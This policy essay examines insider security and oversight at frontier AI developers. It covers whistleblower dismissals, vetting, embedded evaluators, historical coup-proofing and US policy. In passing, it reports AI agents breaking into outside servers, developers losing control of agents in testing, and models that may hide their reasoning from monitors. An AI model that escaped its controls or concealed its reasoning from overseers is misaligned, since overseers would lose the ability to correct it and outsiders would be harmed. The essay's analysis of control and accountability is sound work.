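On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November.

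### The earlier case of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

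He gave a fuller account in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had removed sensitive details from the document, and that the company had objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said he had received a formal warning for sending board members his memo about the danger of foreign theft, and that OpenAI had named the memo as a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his firing.

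Aschenbrenner and Balesni each say they removed the secrets from a document before sharing it, and each had also taken a concern to a board member, but their concerns were almost opposite. Aschenbrenner thought OpenAI was too careless about spies, while Balesni thought it might make its models too opaque. A company can therefore come into conflict with employees who want more secrecy as well as those who want more openness. Two disputes in a company with thousands of employees do not prove a pattern, but Aschenbrenner's warning seems more justified after two years in which researchers reached OpenAI's internal code and prosecutors accused one of its engineers of bugging a conference room.

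### When secrecy protects people and when it hides failures

OpenAI had good reasons to investigate the leak. A rival could use a description of a new model design without stealing any files. Pachocki worried publicly that talk of such designs might start a race to build models that nobody can monitor, so secrecy about them could protect the public as well as OpenAI's profits. The company also could not let each employee decide alone what counted as secret. A researcher might try in good faith to remove everything sensitive and still leave in a detail that a competitor needs. Disappearing messages make such mistakes, and deliberate theft, much harder to trace.

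But the people who decide what is secret may also be those the information would embarrass. According to the Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it replied to questions from Casar on 31 August. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) had already complained in September that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for and that its investigation was too narrow.

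Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to his complaint, OpenAI also admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number could include trivial cases as well as serious ones, and nobody outside the company can tell without details. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and dealt constructively with his office.

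A developer can let more people check its secrets without publishing everything, which would help thieves. A board member or an outside evaluator who has promised confidentiality can read about a model's design, judge whether staff will still be able to monitor it, and report only the conclusion. Each additional reader is another person whom a spy could bribe. If 30 employees know about a design and six evaluators join them, the number of possible leakers rises by a fifth, which is a real but modest risk to take for a check by people whom the chief executive does not employ.

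### Vetting foreign staff

Foreign governments try to recruit AI researchers. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US commission that China had used talent programmes to tempt some to return and had coerced others through Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to make Chinese people abroad go home. An employee who has done nothing wrong can come under pressure because his parents live in China. Eleven US senators used a similar argument when they asked the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs*. They said China's laws force its citizens to help its intelligence services, so no amount of vetting would be enough.

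A ban would seriously harm AI companies. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) reports that about 70 percent of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. Of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China. The Federation of American Scientists says that when a government agency rejects researchers' grant applications on security grounds, the researchers keep their ideas and have more reason to take them to a foreign government. Lohn also says that American policies that repelled foreign talent have helped China recruit.

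Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal. Ahmad Abouammo, who spied for Saudi Arabia at Twitter, was an American citizen. Under the China Initiative, which began in Trump's first term, the US government charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026).

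Even an accurate check would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that two of a company's 1,000 foreign employees work for a foreign service, and that a check catches 90 percent of spies but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. The check would flag about 50 innocent employees and probably both spies, so about 97 percent of those flagged would be innocent. If the company used the check only on 30 people who could copy model weights, it would wrongly flag one or two and could investigate each case properly.

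Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, propose matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access could cause. For most foreign employees, the company would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists. Those who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about their travel to certain countries, contacts with officials there, and financial ties. The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would face something closer to a government security clearance, with repeated checks. The company would also log the questions people ask its internal models and the answers they get, because a model can produce restricted information that is not in any file.

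American export law already gives developers a reason to do this. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide, including for its own foreign staff. The department lifted the order on 30 June. Khawam and Schnabel argue that vetting by access would give the government an alternative to such sudden exclusions.

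The proposal is much better than a ban, but it concentrates on foreign employees, although an American who can copy the weights could do just as much damage. A developer could easily correct this by giving everyone with the same access the same basic vetting and asking about foreign ties only where they are relevant.

The proposal also lets the government keep counterintelligence information to itself and send the company only a recommendation. California law generally lets job applicants request a copy of an outside investigator's report about them. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress could override that rule for the most sensitive AI jobs, because the report would show a suspected spy what investigators know. But an innocent applicant could then lose a job without learning why. The US government usually gives contractors who are refused a clearance a written statement of reasons and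 a chance to appeal, so AI companies should be able to do the same.

### Six tests for a security measure

These cases suggest six tests for any measure that a developer uses against its own staff.

- **A stated purpose.** Staff should know what danger the measure addresses, so that managers cannot quietly use it for something else.
- **The least intrusive means.** The company should not search someone's private phone if its own records would answer the question.
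- **Equal application to leaders.** Executives know the most valuable secrets and should face at least the same checks.
- **Written reasons.** An employee who loses access or a job should learn which rule he broke and, in general terms, how.
- **An independent appeal.** Someone whose pay and position do not depend on the people who made the decision should be able to see the evidence and reverse it.
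- **A protected route to report danger.** Staff need at least one way to raise the alarm without going through the managers they may be accusing.

The table applies them to OpenAI's leak inquiry.

| Test | What is publicly known | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about a model's design | Met |
| Least intrusive means | Investigators looked at personal phones; OpenAI has not said what other evidence they tried first | Unclear |
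| Equal application | Senior staff must also have known the design; OpenAI has not said whether investigators examined their phones | Unclear |
| Written reasons | The researchers say they received none | Apparently not met |
| Independent appeal | The researchers wrote to a safety committee after their dismissal; OpenAI has announced no outside review | Apparently not met |
| Protected route | Balesni could speak to a board member, but Korbak says colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns | Doubtful |

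OpenAI could still fix most of this without revealing secrets. It could tell each researcher in writing which policy they broke, and let an outside lawyer who has promised confidentiality read the evidence and say whether it supports the dismissals. If its case is strong, OpenAI would benefit considerably from such a review. The tests would also allow firm action against a thief, because an investigator can collect evidence without warning the suspect and give reasons afterwards.

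Applying the tests takes time, and a company may have to cut off someone's access within minutes. It can suspend access first and hold the review within days, as long as the suspension does not become permanent by default.

### What the law protects

Until 2024 OpenAI had some departing employees sign agreements that restricted criticism of the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he gave up his equity to keep the right to criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The same article cites a Washington Post report that the inquiry into Altman's conduct after his brief removal had given staff no way to share information confidentially. In June 2024 current and former employees published an open letter asking AI companies to let them raise concerns internally and publicly without retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees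 lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). Five senators then asked OpenAI about its staff agreements. In their *Letter to OpenAI* (Office of Senator Brian Schatz), they pointed out that the company required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers and asked whether it did so itself.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, roughly an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who made a report how the company is responding.

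The Act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not mention organisations such as METR. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive might qualify, if the danger he described was specific enough, but his exchanges with Greenblatt probably would not. Most messages between Korbak and METR probably would not qualify either, even though working with METR was part of his job. The law is designed for an employee who reports a danger to the authorities, and is poorly suited to safety research that depends on daily conversation between companies.

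Employees in other jobs have to rely on California's general protection for people who report suspected violations of the law. A current case may show how far that protection reaches. In June, an engineer named Kim sued xAI and SpaceX, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns about its Grok model. Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) says he had expected xAI to take AI safety seriously because Elon Musk had warned about it for years. According to BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a ruling in his favour could confirm that employees are protected when they raise AI safety concerns inside the company rather than with regulators or the press.

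A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect people who report security lapses that could let a foreign entity obtain AI technology. Aschenbrenner's memo would clearly be such a report. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They also protect people who go public in certain cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

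### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could give staff another way to report problems and let outsiders check a company without making its secrets public. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive.

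CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may object to these publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval.

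Even METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The exclusion of architecture matters because this is the part of a model that worried the OpenAI researchers. METR can still test whether a model's written reasoning matches its behaviour, but it might not learn that the next model will write down less of its reasoning until Anthropic has built it.

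OpenAI is further behind. In late October it said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. OpenAI promised to announce longer collaborations soon. Both companies had pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators when they signed a White House accord in September, but the accord is voluntary, so an evaluator whom a company shuts out would have little recourse.

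Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back still has some reason to be lenient. The number of evaluators is another limit. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people cannot audit a frontier developer and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people with good access can still investigate a particular warning if someone tells them where to look.

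METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. This would be a small burden on a company and would not require it to publish anything. But Wang fears that employees will now be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Private interviews would help only if the company could not punish employees for what they said.

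## Which priorities of state internal security carry over

Many rulers dealt with enemies at home before enemies abroad, but most of them wanted above all to stay in power. An AI developer that copied their methods after finding a hidden recorder, or one of its agents on another company's server, could end up protecting its leaders rather than the people its technology endangers.

### Kautilya on trouble near the throne

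Kautilya's *Arthashastra*, an ancient Indian manual of government, ranks internal troubles above external ones and compares them to a lurking snake. Tradition dates it to about 300 BC, although some scholars think it is later. Kautilya considers trouble from a minister the worst internal kind, because all the activities of government proceed from the minister. He therefore advises the king to keep the treasury and the army under his own control. He also argues that even slight trouble behind a king on campaign matters more than a large profit ahead, since traitors and enemies will make the trouble worse. A king who fears such trouble may have to call off the march.

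Kautilya uses "internal" and "external" differently from a security specialist today. His internal enemies are the minister, the priest, the commander-in-chief and the heir to the throne. His external enemies include tribal chiefs and conquered kings, but also district chiefs and the officer in charge of the border, who serve the king and whom an AI developer would call insiders. Kautilya is largely comparing people at court with people in the provinces, so his ranking gives little support for putting employees ahead of foreign spies.

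Kautilya comes closer to that question when he sorts plots by who starts them and who helps. From least to most dangerous, these are plots by outsiders with inside help, insiders with outside help, outsiders alone, and insiders alone. A recruited insider would fall into one of the two less dangerous groups. Kautilya also thought that foreigners could hardly win local people over, but a modern company should not count on this, since Saudi Arabia managed to recruit employees at Twitter.

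Many of Kautilya's remedies are murderous, including poison and spies who turn plotters against one another. But when a minister or general has turned against the king, Kautilya first suggests that the king give up "his own fault". Alternatively, the king can point to the danger from an external enemy, which he could do without correcting anything. Kautilya also treats the king as a possible danger. Advisers can guide an ignorant king, but one who is determined to ignore the principles of good government will ruin himself and his kingdom.

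### Machiavelli's two fears

In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli argued that a ruler has to fear both his subjects and foreign powers. He thought that good arms and good allies would protect a ruler from foreign powers, and that a ruler who was secure abroad would usually have quiet at home as well. He therefore did not generally put internal enemies first. The exception was conspiracy, and his main remedy was for the ruler to avoid being hated.

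Machiavelli reasoned that a conspirator cannot act alone and has to look for help among the discontented. Anyone he tells about the plot can denounce him for a sure reward, whereas joining him offers a doubtful gain and great danger. If the public likes the ruler, the plotters also have nowhere to hide afterwards. When the Canneschi family murdered Annibale Bentivogli, the prince of Bologna, the people rose and killed the Canneschi.

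This protection depends on accomplices having their own interests, so it works reasonably well against a group of employees but does little against copies of an AI model.

Machiavelli was less confident about rulers who depended on their soldiers. Only two of the ten Roman emperors he considers, from Marcus Aurelius to Maximinus, came to a good end. Pertinax fell because he tried to make his soldiers live honestly. Caracalla killed a centurion's brother and threatened the centurion every day, but kept him in the bodyguard. The centurion killed Caracalla. Machiavelli concluded that a ruler should avoid seriously injuring the people who serve close to him.

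Machiavelli praised the French parliament, which could restrain the nobles and protect the people without involving the king. He liked it partly because it let the king avoid blame for unpopular decisions. A company could set up a review board for the same reason, and the board might then shield the company's leaders from blame without ever restraining them.

### Chiang Kai-shek fights the Communists first

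In July 1931 Chiang Kai-shek, who led China's Nationalist government, told the country that it had to wipe out the Communists before it could resist Japan. Chiculture, a Hong Kong website on Chinese history, quotes his slogan as "first internal pacification, then external resistance". In September Japan began to seize Manchuria, in the north-east, but Chiang kept to his priorities. Between the end of 1930 and the autumn of 1934 he launched five campaigns against the Communists' rural bases, and he made concessions to Japan to delay war.

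Chiang had reasons for this order. Shao-Kang Chu, in *On Chiang Kai-Shek's position on resisting Japan* (1999), cites a confidential party document from 1934 that described a shortage of money and petrol, poor transport and low morale. Chu argues that Chiang considered Japan the greater enemy but wanted to unify China first. Chiang also knew of many precedents, such as Zhao Pu's advice to a Song emperor in the tenth century to secure peace at home before expelling outsiders.

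The policy could work only if concessions delayed Japan long enough and Chinese soldiers kept fighting other Chinese in the meantime. The fifth campaign drove the Communists from their bases and killed or scattered most of their army. But the public grew angry at the concessions, and thousands of students demonstrated in Beijing in December 1935.

Chiang expected General Zhang Xueliang to finish off the Communists, but Zhang had secretly agreed a truce with them. Japanese officers had assassinated Zhang's father in 1928. *Chiang Kai-shek's 'secret deal' at Xian*, a study based on Chiang's diary and papers, describes what happened when Chiang came to Xi'an on 4 December 1936 to take charge himself. On 9 December Zhang met student demonstrators and promised them he would act within a week. The next day Chiang dismissed Zhang's arguments as naive and reportedly said the authorities should suppress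 the students, with guns if necessary. Zhang's bodyguards captured Chiang on 12 December.

Chiang went free on 25 December, after his relatives negotiated an unwritten agreement that included an end to the campaign against the Communists. According to the study, his captors' demands mattered less to him than his new belief that Stalin would support China in a war with Japan. Full-scale war began in 1937. The Communists recovered and expanded during the war, and took control of mainland China in 1949.

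Chiang's defeat does not prove that he chose the wrong order. He had come close to destroying the Communists, and according to the study, nobody can know whether they would have survived his final campaign. Chu notes that historians disagree about whether the policy was wise. But Chiang created a new internal enemy by ordering a general to carry out priorities the general considered a betrayal of the country. An AI company depends on its engineers at least as much as Chiang depended on that general, and it cannot force them to stay.

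Chiang's sequence also required the internal war to end. A developer's internal threats never end, because each new employee and each new model brings some risk. If a developer put off strengthening its defences against spies until it had dealt with every internal threat, it would never strengthen them.

### What rulers do when they fear a coup

A ruler may fear his own officers more than a foreign army. Steven David's *Explaining Third World Alignment* (1991) argued that leaders of many poorer states worry most about internal threats, and that scholars had left these out by assuming that states form alliances mainly to resist other states. Between 1945 and mid-1985, there were at least 183 successful coups and 174 failed ones in the Third World, so about half of the known attempts succeeded.

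David called his alternative "omnibalancing". Leaders look at all the threats to their rule, internal and external, and choose the allies who will help them survive the worst. They may therefore appease a hostile state to get help against enemies at home. In 1977, for example, Ethiopia's military ruler, Mengistu Haile Mariam, turned to the Soviet Union, although it had armed neighbouring Somalia. An alliance that suits the leader may be bad for the country.

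An executive can also seek outside help in an internal dispute. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to him and the staff who supported him, which strengthened his position considerably. Although Microsoft was not OpenAI's enemy, a leader who needs an outside ally to keep his job might give that ally access or influence that the company would be wiser to withhold.

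Rulers can also try to make coups harder, which political scientists call coup-proofing. Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) examines how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this. There were 55 attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Attempts in Iraq and Syria then became much rarer. Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were both still ruling 20 years later, despite military defeats.

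Quinlivan found five measures common to the three countries. Rulers gave the most sensitive posts to people tied to them by family, ethnicity or religion. They built a second armed force beside the regular army, and set up several security agencies to watch the army and one another. They encouraged professional skill among regular officers, and they funded all of these measures.

The size of a loyal group limits how far a ruler can rely on it. Alawites, Asad's religious minority, made up 12 percent of Syrians, and men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 percent of the population. If every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them for every 1,000 Syrians (1,000 × 0.12 × 0.114). That is far more than the roughly two police officers per 1,000 people in the United States, but fewer than the 20 or so that Quinlivan thought a serious internal conflict might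 require. A large army takes many more people, so a ruler who wants one has to recruit from groups he trusts less. Obedient AI systems could remove this limit, which is part of the worry about AI-enabled coups.

Scholars disagree about how well coup-proofing works. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, cites several analyses that found it makes coups less likely. He also expects it to make civil conflict more likely when a ruler fears a coup too much to let his best-protected units leave the capital. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coups became rarer but the underlying risk stayed high. On that view, coup-proofing gives a ruler more time but does not make his officers more willing to accept him.

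### The cost in battle and on the streets

Coup-proofing can badly weaken an army. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge compared North and South Vietnam from 1963 to 1975, and Iran and Iraq from 1980 to 1988. She found that authoritarian regimes facing serious coup threats tended to run their armies in ways that wasted the armies' strength. Regimes without such threats, but with ambitious aims abroad, tended to run them much better.

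The harmful practices include promoting officers for loyalty, restricting training, keeping decisions at the top and preventing units from communicating directly. Commanders who cannot talk to each other will find it hard to plan a coup, but also to coordinate an attack.

Talmadge found that these practices could vary over time and between units of the same army. According to *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, a related article, the Iraqi army fought better once Saddam Hussein's view of the threats he faced changed. After the war with Iran, the older practices returned, and the army was ineffective again in 1991 and 2003. Those later defeats are weaker evidence than the war with Iran, because Iraq would probably have lost to the United States and its allies however it organised its officers.

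In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, Greitens found a further conflict between defences against two internal threats, coups and popular unrest. To prevent a coup, a dictator needs several rival security agencies staffed from a narrow, trusted group, but controlling unrest requires a single agency with members and informants throughout society. Greitens calls this the "coercive dilemma" because a dictator cannot have the best possible defence against both. Feaver (2019), introducing *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable-10-26*, notes that dictators rank these threats differently and design their security services accordingly.

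Greitens studied Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines under authoritarian rule. She told the Weatherhead East Asian Institute that how a dictator organises security agencies greatly affects the violence ordinary people experience. Divided, exclusive agencies tend to use more violence, partly because agents who know little about a community cannot tell its few militants from everyone else. A company's investigators can make the same mistake if they know nothing about a team's work and treat all its contacts with outsiders as suspicious.

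### Five premises, tested on a company

The case for dealing with internal enemies first usually depends on five premises:

1. The main thing to protect is the ruler's survival.
2. Subjects cannot easily leave.
3. Dissent may turn into revolt.
4. The state may use force.
5. Internal harm stays mostly within the country's borders.

A dictator who loses power may also lose his life, so he has an obvious reason to accept the first premise, but a chief executive who loses his job usually remains rich and free. The board can lawfully dismiss him, and a developer can lose its leader without losing its model weights, its staff or its ability to prevent harm. If he is misusing the developer's models, removing him is its best protection, and a security programme designed to keep him in his job would then increase the danger.

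The second premise is also mostly false for a company. A state can close its borders, but a company's engineers can resign and join a competitor, and California law voids most contracts that would stop them. They take what they remember with them, so a developer that drives out honest staff by treating them as suspects may lose algorithmic insights even if nobody copies a file. The premise is closer to the truth for foreign staff on work visas, who may have only about 60 days to find another employer or leave the United States. It is harder for them to leave if they are treated unfairly, so a company should be especially careful in how it uses its power over them.

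Rulers fear dissent because a protest may encourage soldiers to change sides. Researchers who object to a decision can resign, complain to the board, talk to a regulator or leak a document, but they cannot seize the company and run it. The nearest thing to a revolt at a frontier developer came in 2023, when OpenAI's staff lawfully threatened to leave in support of the chief executive. Leaks can do harm, and a company may investigate them. But much of the dissent at AI companies concerns dangers to other people, so suppressing it deprives the company of information it needs.

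A developer also has much less coercive power than a state. It can suspend an account or dismiss someone, but only the authorities can arrest a suspect or search his home. When OpenAI's staff found the recorder in the conference room, the FBI made the arrest. A company that tries to compensate by pressuring employees, for instance over their private phones, acts without the warrants and courts that are supposed to limit a state.

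The premise about force does hold for AI systems, which a developer can shut down or retrain without a court's permission. Strict controls that would be oppressive for employees can therefore be reasonable for these systems, so a single policy for "insiders" may not suit both.

The fifth premise is only roughly true even for states, since civil wars send refugees and weapons across borders. It fails badly for a frontier developer, whose staff and models can harm people in any country. That risk gives the developer a strong reason to control them, but the reason is a duty to outsiders, not a ruler's right to look after his own territory first. The developer therefore also owes outsiders warnings and a way to complain.

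### When internal security serves the public

Democratic states also look for spies and violent extremists at home, and they can do so without behaving like dictatorships. But officials can use the same informants and wiretaps to protect the public or to protect those in power. In *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), a US Senate committee chaired by Frank Church examined how American agencies had used such methods. It began by asking how the government could protect people's security while preserving their fundamental liberties.

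The Church Committee accepted that foreign spies and terrorists were real dangers, but said the agencies had also used "tactics unworthy of a democracy" (reprinted by Alpha History). It found that they had investigated many people not suspected of a crime, and had regularly collected information about people's private lives and politics that served no legitimate purpose.

The worst abuses came from COINTELPRO, a set of secret FBI programmes that aimed to disrupt domestic groups rather than prosecute their members. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists the programmes' purposes as protecting national security, preventing violence, and "maintaining the existing social and political order". The first two are normal tasks for a police force or security service, but the third is regime protection. The FBI also tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation, and in 1964 sent him an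 anonymous letter that he understood as a suggestion to kill himself.

Dyson's *time future contained in time past* (2013) quotes the committee, which called COINTELPRO a "sophisticated vigilante operation" against free speech and association. The committee added that many of the techniques would have been intolerable even if every target had been violent. It blamed the most serious breaches of duty on senior officials, who were responsible for controlling the agencies and had generally failed to make them obey the law. Some officials had believed that the law did not apply to national security work.

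Under democratic law, an internal security investigation starts with evidence of a particular offence or danger, collects only what is relevant, and answers to people outside the agency who can stop it, whereas regime protection starts with someone whose activities threaten those in charge. A developer can partly test its own motives by asking whether it would open the same inquiry into an executive who had leaked a similar secret to win favourable coverage. If not, it is probably more concerned about criticism than about secrecy.

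### Mistakes a company could copy from states

The FBI treated critics as enemies partly because some groups that criticised the government included violent people or foreign agents. A developer could make a similar mistake. A researcher who often speaks to outside safety groups has more opportunities to leak secrets than one who does not. But if investigators treat such contacts as evidence of disloyalty, they will look hardest at the staff most likely to report a danger. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers carries the same risk, whatever the company intended.

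Some security programmes also protect leaders better than they protect the public. Suppose a chief executive's monthly security report lists leaks to journalists, threats to executives and attempts to break into the company's network, but not attempts by the company's AI agents to access other people's computers. The security team will conclude that the agents matter little. Asking the team to report harm and near misses outside the company would correct this fairly easily.

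Selecting staff for personal loyalty can be even more damaging, because it removes the people most likely to refuse a dangerous order. The table shows what might happen if a chief executive copied Quinlivan's five measures.

| What rulers did | What a chief executive might do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Gave key posts to relatives and members of trusted groups | Put old friends in charge of weights and usage logs | Nobody who controls them is likely to refuse him |
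| Built a second army | Create a security team that answers only to him | The team can watch the board's investigators as well as thieves |
| Set up agencies to spy on the army and one another | Have several monitoring teams report to him separately | Only he can see the whole of an incident |
| Encouraged skill among regular officers | Hire and train good engineers | Better security, if the engineers may also object |
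| Paid for all these forces | Fund duplicate teams and tools | Less money for defence against outsiders |

Talmadge's findings suggest that such a company would also become easier for outsiders to attack. A head of security whom the chief executive chose for loyalty may be worse at finding intruders and may hesitate to report an embarrassing failure. Nobody has tested this analogy from armies on AI companies, but the mechanism is not specific to war.

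Rulers who keep their officers from talking to one another also miss warnings. OpenAI had a similar problem, though there is no evidence that it divided its teams to protect its leaders. The people who dealt with July's outage might have kept the tests offline if they had known what colleagues had seen in May.

This complicates compartmentalisation. Like one of Greitens's dictators, a developer needs division to guard against one danger and wide communication to guard against another. But the developer's problem is easier, because a warning seldom has to include secret information. An engineer can tell every test team that agents have found a route to the internet through a shared service without revealing how the company trained the agents. The company could keep its methods in compartments and send all such warnings to one place, where someone has the authority to stop a test.

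### What a developer can safely borrow

Some internal controls used by states do not depend on having a ruler to protect. The most useful is the rule that no one can carry out a dangerous act alone. Armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons, and a developer could apply it to copying weights, switching off logs, removing a model's safeguards or changing its training to favour someone.

The rule works only if the second person decides independently. Suppose two managers each have a 1 percent chance of approving a harmful request. If they decide independently, the chance that both approve is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If the second manager works for the first and follows his lead half the time, the chance is at least 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 200, which is only half the risk with a single manager. For the same reason, an AI agent's request needs approval from a person or a substantially different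 model, not from another copy of the agent.

The two-person rule also has to apply to the chief executive. American nuclear forces are a poor example because, although two officers must act together to launch a missile, the president alone can order the launch. The officers check that the order is genuine but do not judge whether it is wise. A developer should also require two people to start a dangerous act but only one to stop it, because requiring a second person could delay someone trying to shut down an agent.

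Security staff should be independent of the people they monitor. The rulers Quinlivan studied partly followed this principle by giving their security agencies separate channels for reporting on the army. But all the reports went to the ruler, so nobody monitored him. A developer can also use separate channels, but send the reports to independent board members.

Independence alone doesn't make reviewers trustworthy. Rome's Praetorian Guard was powerful enough to kill the emperor Pertinax, and reviewers who could read every log would be a valuable target for a spy. They should be able to inspect activity but not copy weights or change models, and someone else should record what they inspect. They also need technical skill, because an executive could easily mislead reviewers who don't understand what a training run is for.

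The committee's work is a strong argument for outside review, because senior officials had failed to stop the abuses it described. Its members could demand documents, question officials and publish their findings. In 1976 the Senate created a permanent committee to oversee intelligence, and a 1978 law required the government to obtain court orders for most wiretaps aimed at suspected foreign agents in the United States.

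But the committee examined COINTELPRO years after the FBI had ended it. The programmes began in 1956, and the FBI stopped them in 1971, after burglars stole files from one of its Pennsylvania offices and sent copies to newspapers. Reviewers who arrive that late can establish what happened but cannot prevent it. The discovery of an AI developer's mistakes should not depend on stolen files, so its reviewers need regular access to records while the work is going on, and staff have to be able to tell them where to look.

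## What governments put first, and what only they can do

A government can force a developer to open its records, report its accidents and submit to inspection. In 2026 the US government mostly asked developers to do these things rather than requiring them to. It used its binding powers mainly against foreign rivals and criminals, though the summer's accidents gave it reason to look more closely at developers.

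### How Washington ranks the threats

President Trump signed his main order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets a policy of hardening government and private computer systems against "external threats" and protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. It does not address dishonest employees at AI companies, leaders who misuse models, or models that act outside their instructions. Much of the order prepares for outsiders with strong hacking tools. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal systems and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could find software flaws and distribute fixes.

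Trump also told officials to design a review of the models. After classified tests, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. According to the lobbying firm BGR's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft that Trump refused to sign in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The order mentions insider risk only once, in the conditions for this sharing, so the reference seems to be about officials who might leak or misuse a company's model.

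Under another provision, the attorney general is to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This would work better against criminals than against careless developers, because the main federal law against hacking generally requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. That would be hard to prove against a company that didn't expect its agents to break into computers.

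The accord of 29 September has the opposite emphasis. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it adds no regulatory requirements. Each company promised four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
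- An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator will check it too.
- A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

These promises are almost entirely about what models do. The companies made none about spies, theft by staff or a chief executive's private use of a model, although a determined board committee could look into all of these. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method. The signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in the text printed by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

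Whether that happens depends partly on the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (Trump has told the government to call AI "super intelligence".) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October. Its 120 days therefore end on about 12 February 2027. The group has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, on biological and other dual-use risks, and on "model control and accountability". According to Hindustan Times, the charter also covers civil liberties, standards for advanced models and possible harm from overregulation.

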